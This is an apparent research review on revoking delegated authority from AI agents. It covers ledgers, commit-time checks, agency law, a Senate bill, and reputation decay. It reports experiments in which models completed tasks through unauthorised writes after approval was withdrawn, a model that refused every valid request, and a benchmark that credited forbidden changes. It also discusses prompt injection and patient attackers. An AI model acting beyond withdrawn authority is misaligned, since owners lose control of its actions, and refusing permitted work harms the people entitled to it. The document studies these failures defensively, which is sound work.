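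Denials can also fail to keep a party out. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found that when several denials interact, two earlier definitions could admit a party even though every chain to it contained someone who had denied it access. A safe definition prevents this but makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Limiting the length of chains makes the problem manageable. A limit of three links would still fit the buyer's whole graph and would keep the forecasts from being passed much further.

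### Why a list of current access is not enough

A table of who can currently reach whom through grants doesn't contain enough information for the buyer to work out who should lose access after a withdrawal. Suppose the graph also had a grant directly from the buyer to the foundry. The table for 10 May would be the same, since the buyer could already reach the foundry through other grants. But if the buyer then withdrew the grants to B and C, the foundry would still have access on 11 May, whereas in the original graph it would lose it.

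Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, prove how common such cases are. Line up the owner and N other parties in a single chain. Any grant that skips ahead in the chain leaves the table unchanged, because the later party was reachable anyway. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and each may be present or absent, so at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

different sets of grants share one table. For any two of them, some series of later revocations leads to different decisions. With four outside parties there are six shortcuts and 64 sets. With 20 parties there are 190 shortcuts.

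Supporting revocation takes little storage. Without it, a system with N parties would need only one yes-or-no fact per party for each permission. With revocation, it may need one for every possible grant, or N² per permission. For 1,000 parties, that is a million facts, or about 125 kilobytes. Allowing each party only one grantor would reduce the storage needed, but then the foundry could not hold grants from both B and C, and it would lose access whenever its only grantor did.

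So the buyer should keep a ledger that records, for each grant, the grantor, the receiver, exactly what it covers, its start and end, whether the receiver may pass it on, which earlier grant it depends on, and whether anyone has revoked it. Under a rule like System R's, the ledger must also record the order of grants. Choi and colleagues require the earlier grant to cover the whole term of the later one, so the foundry could not give the dealer access beyond 30 June.

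### Language models as record keepers

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They wrote pairs of short histories. The two histories in each pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly, so a model that always refused or always agreed would score zero.

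Four open-weight models first worked from an extract of events limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text, not credentials). Three of them got 0 of 16 pairs right and the other got 2. When the researchers added a trusted decision from the ledger, three models got all 16 right and the other got 15. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from the extract, where no model could have done better because the two extracts in every pair were identical. The comparison shows how much information a summary can lose, but it is weak evidence of how well models reason.

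A second test is closer to how an agent with a memory would work. Two of the open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, received events in batches of eight and rewrote their notes after each batch, within a limit of 1,024 tokens, which was always enough to hold the exact ledger.

| What the model had when it answered | Qwen, pairs right out of 96 | Gemma, pairs right out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact ledger | 94 | 88 |
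| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| Its own notes | 57 | 61 |

Some notes left out a grant that another grant depended on. In other cases the notes were good enough, but the model still answered wrongly. When permissions had expired, ordinary software applying Gemma's notes made the right decisions in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

The histories were synthetic and there were only a few models, so the error rates may not carry over to a real purchasing agent or a stronger model. Even a stronger model could not recover a grant that had been dropped from its notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found more research on building up and retrieving stored information than on governing it or giving it up.

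The researchers also put a gate between the model and its actions. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect in the set where the check was only advisory, and none did in the set where the gate could block them. But the gate can't catch the opposite error, in which the purchasing agent wrongly decides that the foundry has lost its permission, because the agent then attempts nothing. To protect the foundry as well, the purchasing agent should get the decision from the ledger before it refuses anyone.

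### Work that was already under way

A ledger that correctly records who may act from now on does not stop work that someone started earlier. Suppose the buyer has also let the supplier's agent book furnace time at the buyer's expense. On 9 May the agent places a job with a scheduling service that the freight company also uses. The service reserves a slot and queues a message to confirm it later. On 11 May the buyer cancels the supplier's task, revokes its token and learns that its process has stopped. On 12 May the service reads the queued message and confirms the booking.

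Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of the buyer's observations could rule this out:

| What the buyer observes | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | Subtasks and reservations take effect anyway; MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use, treat cancellation as a request |
| The supplier's token no longer works | Jobs that the service has already accepted, or credentials derived from the token, may not depend on a new check of it |
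| The supplier's process has stopped | Timers and queued messages on other machines continue |
| One service reports that it has no work left | A message from another service is still on its way |

Shutting down the whole scheduling service would stop the booking, but also the freight company's work. Zhu and Wang instead aim for what they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, and it is quiescent once nothing more can take effect on its authority, even if the services involved are still doing other work. The buyer could treat its grants to B and C as two separate roots.

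The buyer's ledger gives each root a version number. The procedure starts with a cut, in which the ledger raises the number for B's root from, say, 7 to 8. From then on nobody can obtain new authority under version 7. Old jobs can still reach a service that has not received the update, so each service must also install a fence, which checks each action just before it takes effect and refuses any that relies on version 7. If a service accepts a booking after the cut but before its fence is in place, the booking stands, but the service must record exactly what it accepted.

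Each service then lists the tasks, credentials, timers, queued messages and reservations that depend on the old version, and accounts for every one. The services also match the messages they sent against those they received, because two services could both correctly report empty queues while a message between them was still in transit.

Independent support needs more care here than in the ledger. Suppose the foundry is running a job that started under B's root but could also rely on C's. The job may continue after B's is withdrawn, but only if the service explicitly moves it to C's authority in a single step and records the change. Without that change, the supplier's authority would stay in effect under the foundry's name, but deleting the job would punish the foundry for the supplier's conduct. A job that needs both permissions must stop when either one ends.

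The procedure has three possible results. "Quiescent" means the services have accounted for everything, and "not quiescent" means the procedure found live work. The result is "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service cannot be reached or offers no way to inspect its queue. Waiting does not change an indeterminate result to "quiescent", because a service that has been silent for an hour may have finished or may be about to confirm the booking.

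Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 small scenarios, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. A late action took effect in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that used a cut but no fences. Two runs with both a cut and fences blocked the late action, as did runs with a restart and with an out-of-date process. A separately written checker accepted all 17 records and rejected 44 that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

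Zhu and Wang chose both the scenarios and the expected results, and the tests involved no outside provider. The tests support the claim that a cut without fences is too weak, since one counterexample is enough to show that, but they cannot show how often real services would return "indeterminate", which matters more to the buyer. The guarantee covers only services that are on the buyer's list and report truthfully.

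When the result is indeterminate, the procedure leaves the buyer to decide what to do. The buyer can treat the supplier's old authority as possibly still valid, and refuse or double-check any booking that relies on it, without changing the foundry's access through C. The buyer can also make indeterminate results rarer by requiring every onward grant and queued job to have an end date that the service enforces. The result for such a job is then uncertain only until that date.

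## Acting after a permission has ended but before the agent knows

An agent can check its permission and still act without it, because the permission can end between the check and the act. Suppose an agent has to install a new version of a program on a company's servers. It reads the release manager's approval and starts preparing the files. The manager then withdraws the approval, but the agent does not know this and sends the files to an installation service. The program, the server and the instructions are the same as before, so a check for changed files finds nothing wrong. The service installs the program and reports success.

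*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses this case to show that an agent can succeed at a task it no longer has authority to perform. Security engineers call the general fault a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. A token that expires after five minutes would shorten the gap between check and use but not close it, and a pushed notice of revocation could arrive just after the agent's last check.

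### What has to hold at the commit point

The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still withhold an action's lasting effect. Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule for that moment, commit-time authorisation, under which at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect. Suppose the buyer lets the supplier's agent move delivery dates in the buyer's ordering system, with a manager's approval for each change. A full justification then has five parts:

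| Part | What must be true when the system makes the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval names this exact action | The manager still approves moving order 42 to 15 June |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The order is still for 500 castings |
| Dependency | Any earlier steps are complete | The foundry has confirmed the new date |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The request moves order 42, and moves it to 15 June |
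| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | The buyer has not cancelled the task |

The buyer can leave out a premise, dependency or eligibility condition that does not matter, but every justification needs a grant and a binding.

Different systems often hold these facts, and a service that collects them one by one can combine them into an approval that nobody gave. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a change to a ticket, an entry in a request-tracking system. The owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but leaves approval 3 in place.

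| | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

If a service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current ticket version, it finds approval 3 in the first check and approval 4 in the second. Both results are correct, but no live approval covers the current version. Version 8, the current one, might contain a complaint that the owner had not seen when giving approval 3.

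If J stands for a justification and s for one of its parts, the correct test and the faulty one differ only in their order:

correct: ∃J ∀s valid(J, s)

faulty: ∀s ∃J valid(J, s)

The correct test requires every part of a single justification to be valid, while the faulty test accepts valid parts from different justifications. To prevent this error, each fact carries its justification's identifier, and the service rejects any combination of facts with different identifiers. If one approval lapses but another complete one remains, the action can still go ahead, much as the foundry kept its access through the freight company.

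The service must also check and act in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro tested several weaker arrangements in which one service held the approvals and another the tickets. Checking only the ticket's version let through changes whose approval the owner had withdrawn. Rereading both services just before the change caught earlier withdrawals but missed any that came between the rereading and the change.

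When one service holds all the facts, it can lock them while it makes the change. When there are two services, the approval service can issue a reservation, a single-use pass for one exact change, and the other service uses it up as it writes. Like a lease, a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval in the meantime. If it lasts τ seconds and each clock may be wrong by up to ε seconds, the change can take effect up to τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issues the pass. For a ten-second reservation and clocks that may be wrong by half a second, the maximum delay is 11 seconds. A buyer that cannot accept this delay needs reservations it can cancel, or two services that commit together.

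Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that every action passing through such a service has a complete justification at the commit point. The proof assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact and that no action can bypass the service. It also relies on honest sources to rule out mixtures such as combining approvals 3 and 4. If the buyer forgets to include a condition that there be no threat status, the service will correctly apply an incomplete policy on 11 May and move the delivery.

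The program that selects a justification added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler checker enforcing the same rule. Unnecessary refusals can be a bigger problem than this delay. When sixteen programs tried to change one record at the same moment, one succeeded and the other fifteen were refused, because the successful change created a new version and made their requests out of date. Narrower conditions can prevent some refusals when the changes are unrelated. In nine tests with harmless changes elsewhere in the system, all nine actions went through when the conditions covered only relevant facts, and none did when they covered the whole service.

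### What agents did when their authority changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice a change in their permission themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks in which they read records, prepared an update and wrote it. Their instructions allowed the update only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Each model did every task once with each of two such changes, for 36 runs in each of three setups. In the first, the agent received no signal. In the second, it received a notice along with the result of its preparation. In the third, it had a tool for looking up the current status.

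The table counts the runs in which an agent completed its task through an unauthorised action, on services that did not enforce the rule.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool only | Looked up the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
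| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface rejected many of its runs under a cybersecurity filter that also blocks harmless work. The remaining runs may not be typical.

The models are only partly at fault for the high counts of unauthorized completions when they got no signal of a change. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval or closed the route, and the ordinary reading tools could not show this. Any agent that finished the task after such a change did so without authority. An agent could have found the other 14 changes by reading the records again. GPT still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13, while Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

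Notices helped more than the status tool, probably because the agents did not have to ask for them. GPT nearly always used the tool, and did almost as well with it as with a notice. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with notices happened because it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

The tasks were synthetic and each ran only once per condition, so a difference of a few runs between two models means little. The effect of notices is better supported, because Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change, and a notice reduced unauthorised completions for all five models.

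The same tasks also ran on services that enforced the rule at the commit point. No unauthorised action took effect there, but the design guaranteed that result because the services and the scoring program applied the same rule. The design did not determine what the agents did after the change. In 42 runs per model, the agent could recover by an authorised route, such as getting a fresh confirmation. GPT did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. If the supplier's agent gives up after a refusal, the buyer is safe, but both companies may lose a delivery that the manager would have approved again.

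Ordinary benchmarks can miss unauthorised actions. τ-bench tests customer-service agents and scores its retail tasks by comparing the final database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three of these tasks and withdrew it immediately before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the forbidden change in all three of their runs, and Qwen did so in one. The benchmark's scorer gave all 13 of these runs full credit. A buyer choosing a purchasing agent could not use such a score to tell how the agent handles a withdrawn permission.

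Better models alone would not stop agents from acting on permissions that have ended. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action, then carry it out without rereading the approval or the record. In one test, the owner changed something during the pause, and the model had no turn in which to react. LangChain carried out all 28 of the resulting unauthorised writes. In matching runs that added a check when each write was about to be committed, the software refused all 28.

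A model can also be too cautious. In a simpler test, the agents received an explicit flag when a record was no longer valid. GPT went ahead in only 4 of 215 flagged runs, while Qwen did so in 207. But GPT also refused all 54 valid requests, because it would not proceed without rechecking them and the test did not allow that.

Some deployed products have had similar faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about faults since fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, three products that can run commands on a user's computer. In 12 cases, nothing had changed since the approval, and the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running an approved program with different arguments. The other five concern the gap between checking and acting, because an approval stayed in force after a relevant change. OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten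 it, or carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories come from OpenClaw, and the collection does not measure how often agents fail in general.

### The opposite rule in the law of agency

Commit-time authorisation depends only on the permission's current state. In the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, what the other party had reason to believe also matters.

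Suppose the buyer's purchasing manager has ordered castings from the foundry for three years. On 11 May the buyer takes away the manager's authority to place orders but does not tell the foundry. The manager orders 500 castings the next day, and the foundry makes them. The buyer will probably have to pay for them.

Actual authority is the authority that a principal has really given. Apparent authority arises when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal, and the belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority continues.

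Under the preceding section of the Restatement, a principal's revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so an agent that acts before then still has actual authority. Santos-Grueiro's scoring would count the same action as unauthorised.

The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the purchasing agent is not an agent in this legal sense. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy or reach a similar result through contract law. A commit-time check in the buyer's software can also stop an order after the authority ends, and agency law can determine who pays if an order is placed anyway.

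One argument for apparent authority is that the loss should fall on the party that could most cheaply have prevented it. The buyer knows about the withdrawal immediately and can warn the foundry with one message. The foundry has no reason to suspect a change, so it would have to call the buyer before accepting every order to protect itself. If each call or message costs €5 and the foundry receives 200 orders between changes of authority, the calls would cost €1,000, compared with €5 for the message. The buyer also led the foundry to rely on the manager. If the foundry bore the loss, the buyer would have less reason to send the message.

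### When a check costs almost nothing

Software can make the checks cheaper than the one message. If the foundry's system can query the buyer's for a hundredth of a cent, 200 checks cost two cents. A foundry that knows about the service and does not use it would struggle to argue that its belief was reasonable, which makes the case for making the buyer pay much weaker.

But a query shows only what the buyer has recorded. If the buyer withdraws the authority on 11 May but does not update its status service until 14 May, a foundry that checks on 12 May has done all it can. The buyer should then bear the loss, as it should if it offers no status service.

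Checking a token's status may also fail to reveal a limit on a single task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one using a general authorisation that the user may have given weeks earlier. A status check would not have helped the retailer, because the token was valid and the instruction not to buy never left the company that runs the agent. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider sign a record of the limits on each task, which the retailer would check at checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can already record a user's limits, but according to Luitel it does not determine who bears the loss.

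Agents may also skip checks that are easy to make. All five models in Santos-Grueiro's study could easily look up the status, but only GPT did so regularly. If the foundry bore the loss whenever it failed to check, it would have a strong reason to put the query in ordinary code, where a model could not skip it. Sending a notice is also easy for software, so the buyer should send one, but the foundry should still check because notices can get lost.

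A short gap remains between the answer and the order. The buyer and the foundry can agree in advance who bears the risk of a withdrawal during that gap, using something like Santos-Grueiro's reservation. When the foundry asks about an order, the buyer could promise to honour it if the foundry accepts within 60 seconds, which would in effect give the agent apparent authority for that minute. The buyer would bear the loss if it withdrew the agent's permission during the minute, and the foundry would bear the risk of accepting later without checking again.

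### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would legally require the authority of some consumer agents to be revocable. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), and it has not become law.

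The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would let users of large online platforms appoint a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user expressly authorises to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Luitel describes the introduced bill's definition in nearly the same terms.

Under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have 180 days after enactment to write rules that give users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and promptly notify the platform. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have the same period to identify or develop technical standards, including ones for communicating revocations and putting them into effect in real time. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission.

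These provisions would shorten the gap between a withdrawal and the agent's last action, but the draft does not define "promptly". It also states that a platform "may" cut off an agent after the user revokes consent, but does not expressly require it to. The technical standards could shorten the gap further if they included a check at the commit point.

The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts after its permission has ended but before it knows. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, found that the introduced version leaves open when an agent binds its user under agency, contract or payment law, and does not divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authority. Courts would therefore still have to decide whether a platform could rely on authority that the user had already withdrawn. Agents would have to keep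 real-time records, but Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require a verifiable chain linking different companies' records. Without one, it may be hard to establish whether a revocation reached the platform before a purchase.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) makes an economic case for a similar compromise. In its model, users and agent makers invest too little if platforms can exclude every agent. If users can bring in any agent, its maker spends too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour protected access for agents that meet verifiable requirements, one of which is that users can revoke the agent's authority. Their simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate the effects of any actual law.

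The draft covers consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it would not govern the buyer's direct dealings with its supplier, but its rules on exclusion are a useful comparison. A platform that rejects an agent for failing its security standards would have to give reasons and allow the provider 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Another clause would let a platform cut off an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", with no stated limit on how long the exclusion may last.

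## How long evidence of a threat stays informative

The buyer needs its own time limit when it restricts the supplier's agent on 11 May. It can base that limit on how quickly the evidence becomes less informative. The hidden instructions from 10 May are strong evidence about the agent on 11 May but much weaker evidence about it a year later, because the supplier may have repaired it by then. A buyer may also want a restriction to deter another breach, but a time limit for that purpose has to be calculated separately.

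### A counterparty that can change

Assume that a counterparty is either hostile or benign on any given day and can switch overnight. Let h be the daily chance that a benign one turns hostile, and r the daily chance that a hostile one turns benign. If p is today's probability of hostility and nothing new comes in, tomorrow's is

p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)h = h + (1 − h − r)p

Repeating this step moves the probability towards a base rate of h/(h + r), the long-run share of counterparties that are hostile. Each day, the gap between the probability and the base rate shrinks to (1 − h − r) times its previous size.

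Take h = 0.001 and r = 0.019. A benign counterparty then stays benign for 1,000 days on average, and a hostile one stays hostile for about 53. The base rate is 0.001/0.020, or 5%, and the gap shrinks by 2% a day. If the buyer puts the probability of hostility at 90% after the message of 10 May, then t days later it is

p_t = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.98^t

The half-life, the time it takes old evidence to lose half its weight, is ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 days. The probability is 48% after 34 days, 26% after 69 days and just above 5% after a year.

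### How much risk to accept

The buyer also has to decide how low the probability must fall before it lifts the restriction. Let C be the daily cost of restricting a benign counterparty, and L the daily loss to expect from trusting a hostile one. Restricting costs (1 − p)C on average and trusting costs pL, so the buyer should restrict while

p > C/(C + L)

If C is €100 and L is €900, the threshold is 10%. The probability falls to that level after about 140 days, on 27 September, and the restriction ends. If L is €400, the threshold is 20% and the restriction ends after about 86 days, on 4 August. In this example the same threshold starts and ends the restriction, but a buyer might set two different ones to avoid repeatedly imposing and lifting it.

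The wait depends far more on the speed of change than on the starting probability. With L = 9C, a buyer that was certain of hostility on 10 May would wait 146 days, and one that thought hostility as likely as not would wait 109. Halving both h and r leaves the base rate at 5% but lengthens the wait to 282 days. Of the two, r is harder to estimate, because few companies have seen enough hostile agents to know how long they stay hostile.

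The wait grows quickly as the threshold nears the base rate of 5%. It is 286 days if L = 18C, and at L = 19C the threshold equals the base rate, so the probability never gets below it. At L = 24C the threshold is 4%, and the rule would restrict the supplier's agent forever. But a stranger also has a 5% chance of being hostile, so the same rule would restrict every new supplier. If the buyer cannot accept a 5% risk, it should change its default, for instance by scanning everybody's messages, because restricting only one old offender would leave it exposed to the same risk from everyone else.

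Employers seem to make this mistake when they check criminal records. Dewitt, Bushway and colleagues (2017) found that the existing standards for a reasonable risk of arrest were too strict even for employees without records. Their proposed alternatives would clear most employees without a record and a sizeable minority of those with one, while keeping the risk within what employers already accept from people with no record.

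A buyer can also set its threshold too low by ignoring the supplier's costs. If the supplier bears €80 of the €100 and the buyer counts only its own €20, the buyer's threshold is 20/920, or 2.2%, and it never lifts the restriction.

The 5% base rate is only an illustration, and real rates may be much lower. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The model flagged 18 attempts at prompt injection, so at most 0.4% of the agents had a flagged attempt in the sample. Three comments are too few to catch an agent that attacks rarely, and behavior on a social platform is a poor guide to how suppliers behave. But a buyer could count incidents among its own counterparties in the same way.

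### What good conduct adds

So far the buyer has only waited. If it keeps dealing with the supplier's agent under supervision, each clean day is evidence too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds of hostility by the chance of a clean day from a hostile agent, divided by the chance of one from a benign agent. Suppose a benign agent never causes an alarm and a hostile one would give itself away on one day in 20. A clean day then multiplies the odds by 0.95. Odds of 9 to 1 become 8.55 to 1, which hardly matters, but the effect builds up:

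| What the buyer sees while the restriction lasts | Length if L = 9C | Length if L = 4C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 days | 86 days |
| Clean days; a hostile agent would slip on one day in 100 | 98 days | 66 days |
| Clean days; a hostile agent would slip on one day in 20 | 48 days | 35 days |

A demanding test lowers the probability that the supplier's agent is hostile faster than silence alone. After 30 days of silence, that probability is 51%. If the agent then passes a test that a benign agent always passes and a hostile one passes a fifth of the time, the probability drops to 17%, and with L = 9C the restriction ends on day 75.

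This favours restrictions that let the buyer keep watching. If the buyer refuses all messages, it learns nothing and has to wait the full 140 days. Chard and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of Cairn, their system for sharing ratings of agents and tools. They measured how well Cairn identified agents that always gave wrong answers, using the F1 score, which equals 1 when the system catches every such agent and wrongly flags no others. The score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured well-rated partners. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with any agent below a fixed rating, because those agents then got no more work and so no more ratings.

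### Reputation scores that forget

Many systems keep a running score instead of estimating h and r. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a widely copied formula. With g units of good feedback and b units of bad, the expected share of good conduct in future is

(g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives a newcomer with no feedback a score of 0.5, and a party with seven good reports and one bad one a score of 8/10. As ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, the formula assumes that each party has a fixed chance of behaving well, so on its own it gives a three-year-old report as much weight as yesterday's. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the old totals each time new feedback arrives. A factor of 1 keeps all past feedback at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest report. They advise setting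 the factor according to how fast the party is likely to change.

Feedback can carry extra weight, so let the message of 10 May count as eight bad reports. A supplier's agent with no other history then scores 1/10. If every later dealing goes well, the number it needs to reach 0.9 depends on the factor:

| Forgetting factor | Good dealings needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 36 |
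| 0.8 | Never |

With a factor of 0.8, the score can't rise above 0.86, however long the good conduct lasts, because the system discounts old good reports as fast as old bad ones. Faster discounting therefore helps a restricted supplier only up to a point. A buyer that discounts old reports quickly and requires a score above the resulting maximum unintentionally makes the restriction permanent.

With this kind of forgetting, old evidence fades only as new reports arrive. If the buyer blocks the supplier's agent completely, no reports arrive and the score stays at 0.1 for years. Cairn uses the same formula but ties the forgetting to elapsed time, so its scores recover even without new reports.

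### How long an arrest predicts another

Researchers have little data on how long hostile software stays hostile, but plenty on people. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, obtained records for more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980, covering the next 27 years. For each year, they took the people with no new arrest until then and calculated the share who were arrested that year. They then looked for when this share fell to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age.

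| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

The annual risk at that point was between about 9% and 10%, which is high because the general population of young people includes many with recent arrests. People who have never been arrested are a much stricter comparison. Their risk is below 3% even at 16, and the risk for people with a record falls close to theirs but does not quite reach it. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore let the employer choose how large a difference to tolerate. If the employer tolerates five percentage points, someone first arrested at 18 has to go 4.8 years without another arrest after a property offence and 8.0 years after a violent one. The tolerated difference has the same role as the buyer's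 cost threshold, and an employer who tolerates a smaller difference waits longer.

The buyer has to choose a comparison group too. The general population is the closer parallel, because the buyer's default treatment also covers hostile counterparties it has not caught.

The results held up fairly well elsewhere. Blumstein and Nakamura (2012), in *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, added New York arrests from 1985 and 1990 and arrests from Florida and Illinois in 1980. For people aged 19 or 20 who were convicted after their first arrest, they estimated how long the annual risk took to fall below two fixed levels:

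| First offence | Below 10% | Below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 4–7 years | 11–15 years |
| Drugs | 4 years | 10–14 years |
| Property | 3–4 years | 8–11 years |

The differences between states and between years were largest soon after the arrest and shrank over time. In a Dutch study, Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) found that young first offenders needed about ten crime-free years to resemble people who had not offended, while older offenders needed considerably fewer.

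These periods are useful to legislators who decide when a conviction should count as spent, but the buyer can't apply them to software, because people commit fewer crimes as they age and arrests reflect police activity as well as conduct. The New York figures are also lower bounds, because they miss arrests in other states. The method carries over better, since a platform with thousands of agents could measure how often those with 30, 60 or 90 days without an incident cause a new one, and compare that with the rate among all its agents.

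### Counterparties that never change, and those that wait

The arrest records also show a weakness of the two-state model. Blumstein and Nakamura describe a study of 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey. Of those rearrested during more than 20 years of follow-up, half were rearrested within the first 2.2 years. Of those who stayed clean for ten years, only 3.3% were convicted again in the next ten. Risk that falls this steeply and then flattens out does not have a single half-life. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest both that the people most prone to crime are rearrested early and drop out of the clean group, and that those who stay clean become more settled in a law-abiding life.

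Hostile agents probably differ from one another too. Suppose the buyer's 90% probability of hostility consists of an 85% chance that the supplier's agent is hostile but could change and a 5% chance that it is permanently hostile. Without new evidence, the probability of hostility settles just under 10% instead of at 5%. The restriction then lasts 286 days instead of 140 with L = 9C, and 102 days instead of 86 with L = 4C. A small chance of permanent hostility therefore extends the restriction more when the buyer is more cautious.

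Supervised dealings will soon expose a permanently hostile agent that keeps attacking. A patient attacker, which behaves well until the restriction ends, is harder to deal with because it is as likely as a benign agent to have a clean day. Suppose the 5% is the probability of a patient attacker, and other hostile agents misbehave on one day in 20. After 60 clean days, the probability that the supplier's agent is a patient attacker has risen from 5% to 13%, because the clean days have made an impatient attacker unlikely but are fully consistent with a patient one. With L = 9C, neither time nor good conduct would ever end the restriction.

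Jøsang and Ismail mention a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard from a security company, sets minimum waiting times before an agent can move to a higher spending limit. Sharif acknowledges that a patient attacker could still reach the top level in 60 days or more and then spend up to $50,000 in a single transaction. The draft relies on that cap, extra audits and alarms for unusually large payments to limit the damage.

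A running score does not solve the problem, because it averages past outcomes and does not measure what the other party plans to do. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) makes this explicit in a model where a receiver scores a sender's honesty and an undetected lie leaves the score unchanged. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends keeping the whole history of a score and comparing recent with long-term behaviour, which can reveal a party that repeatedly builds up a reputation and then exploits it. This comparison helps only after the first betrayal. Before then, the buyer needs evidence that a patient attacker could not easily produce, such as an independent inspection of the repaired agent, or has to limit how much it can lose in one dealing.

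### When the software changes overnight

People usually change gradually, but a supplier can replace the AI model behind its agent in an evening. According to a 2026 draft on agent trust at the IETF, which develops internet standards, an agent with valid credentials can still behave maliciously because of prompt injection, model drift or fine-tuning attacks. A calculation with fixed daily h and r spreads such changes evenly over time, so it adjusts too slowly on the day of a replacement.

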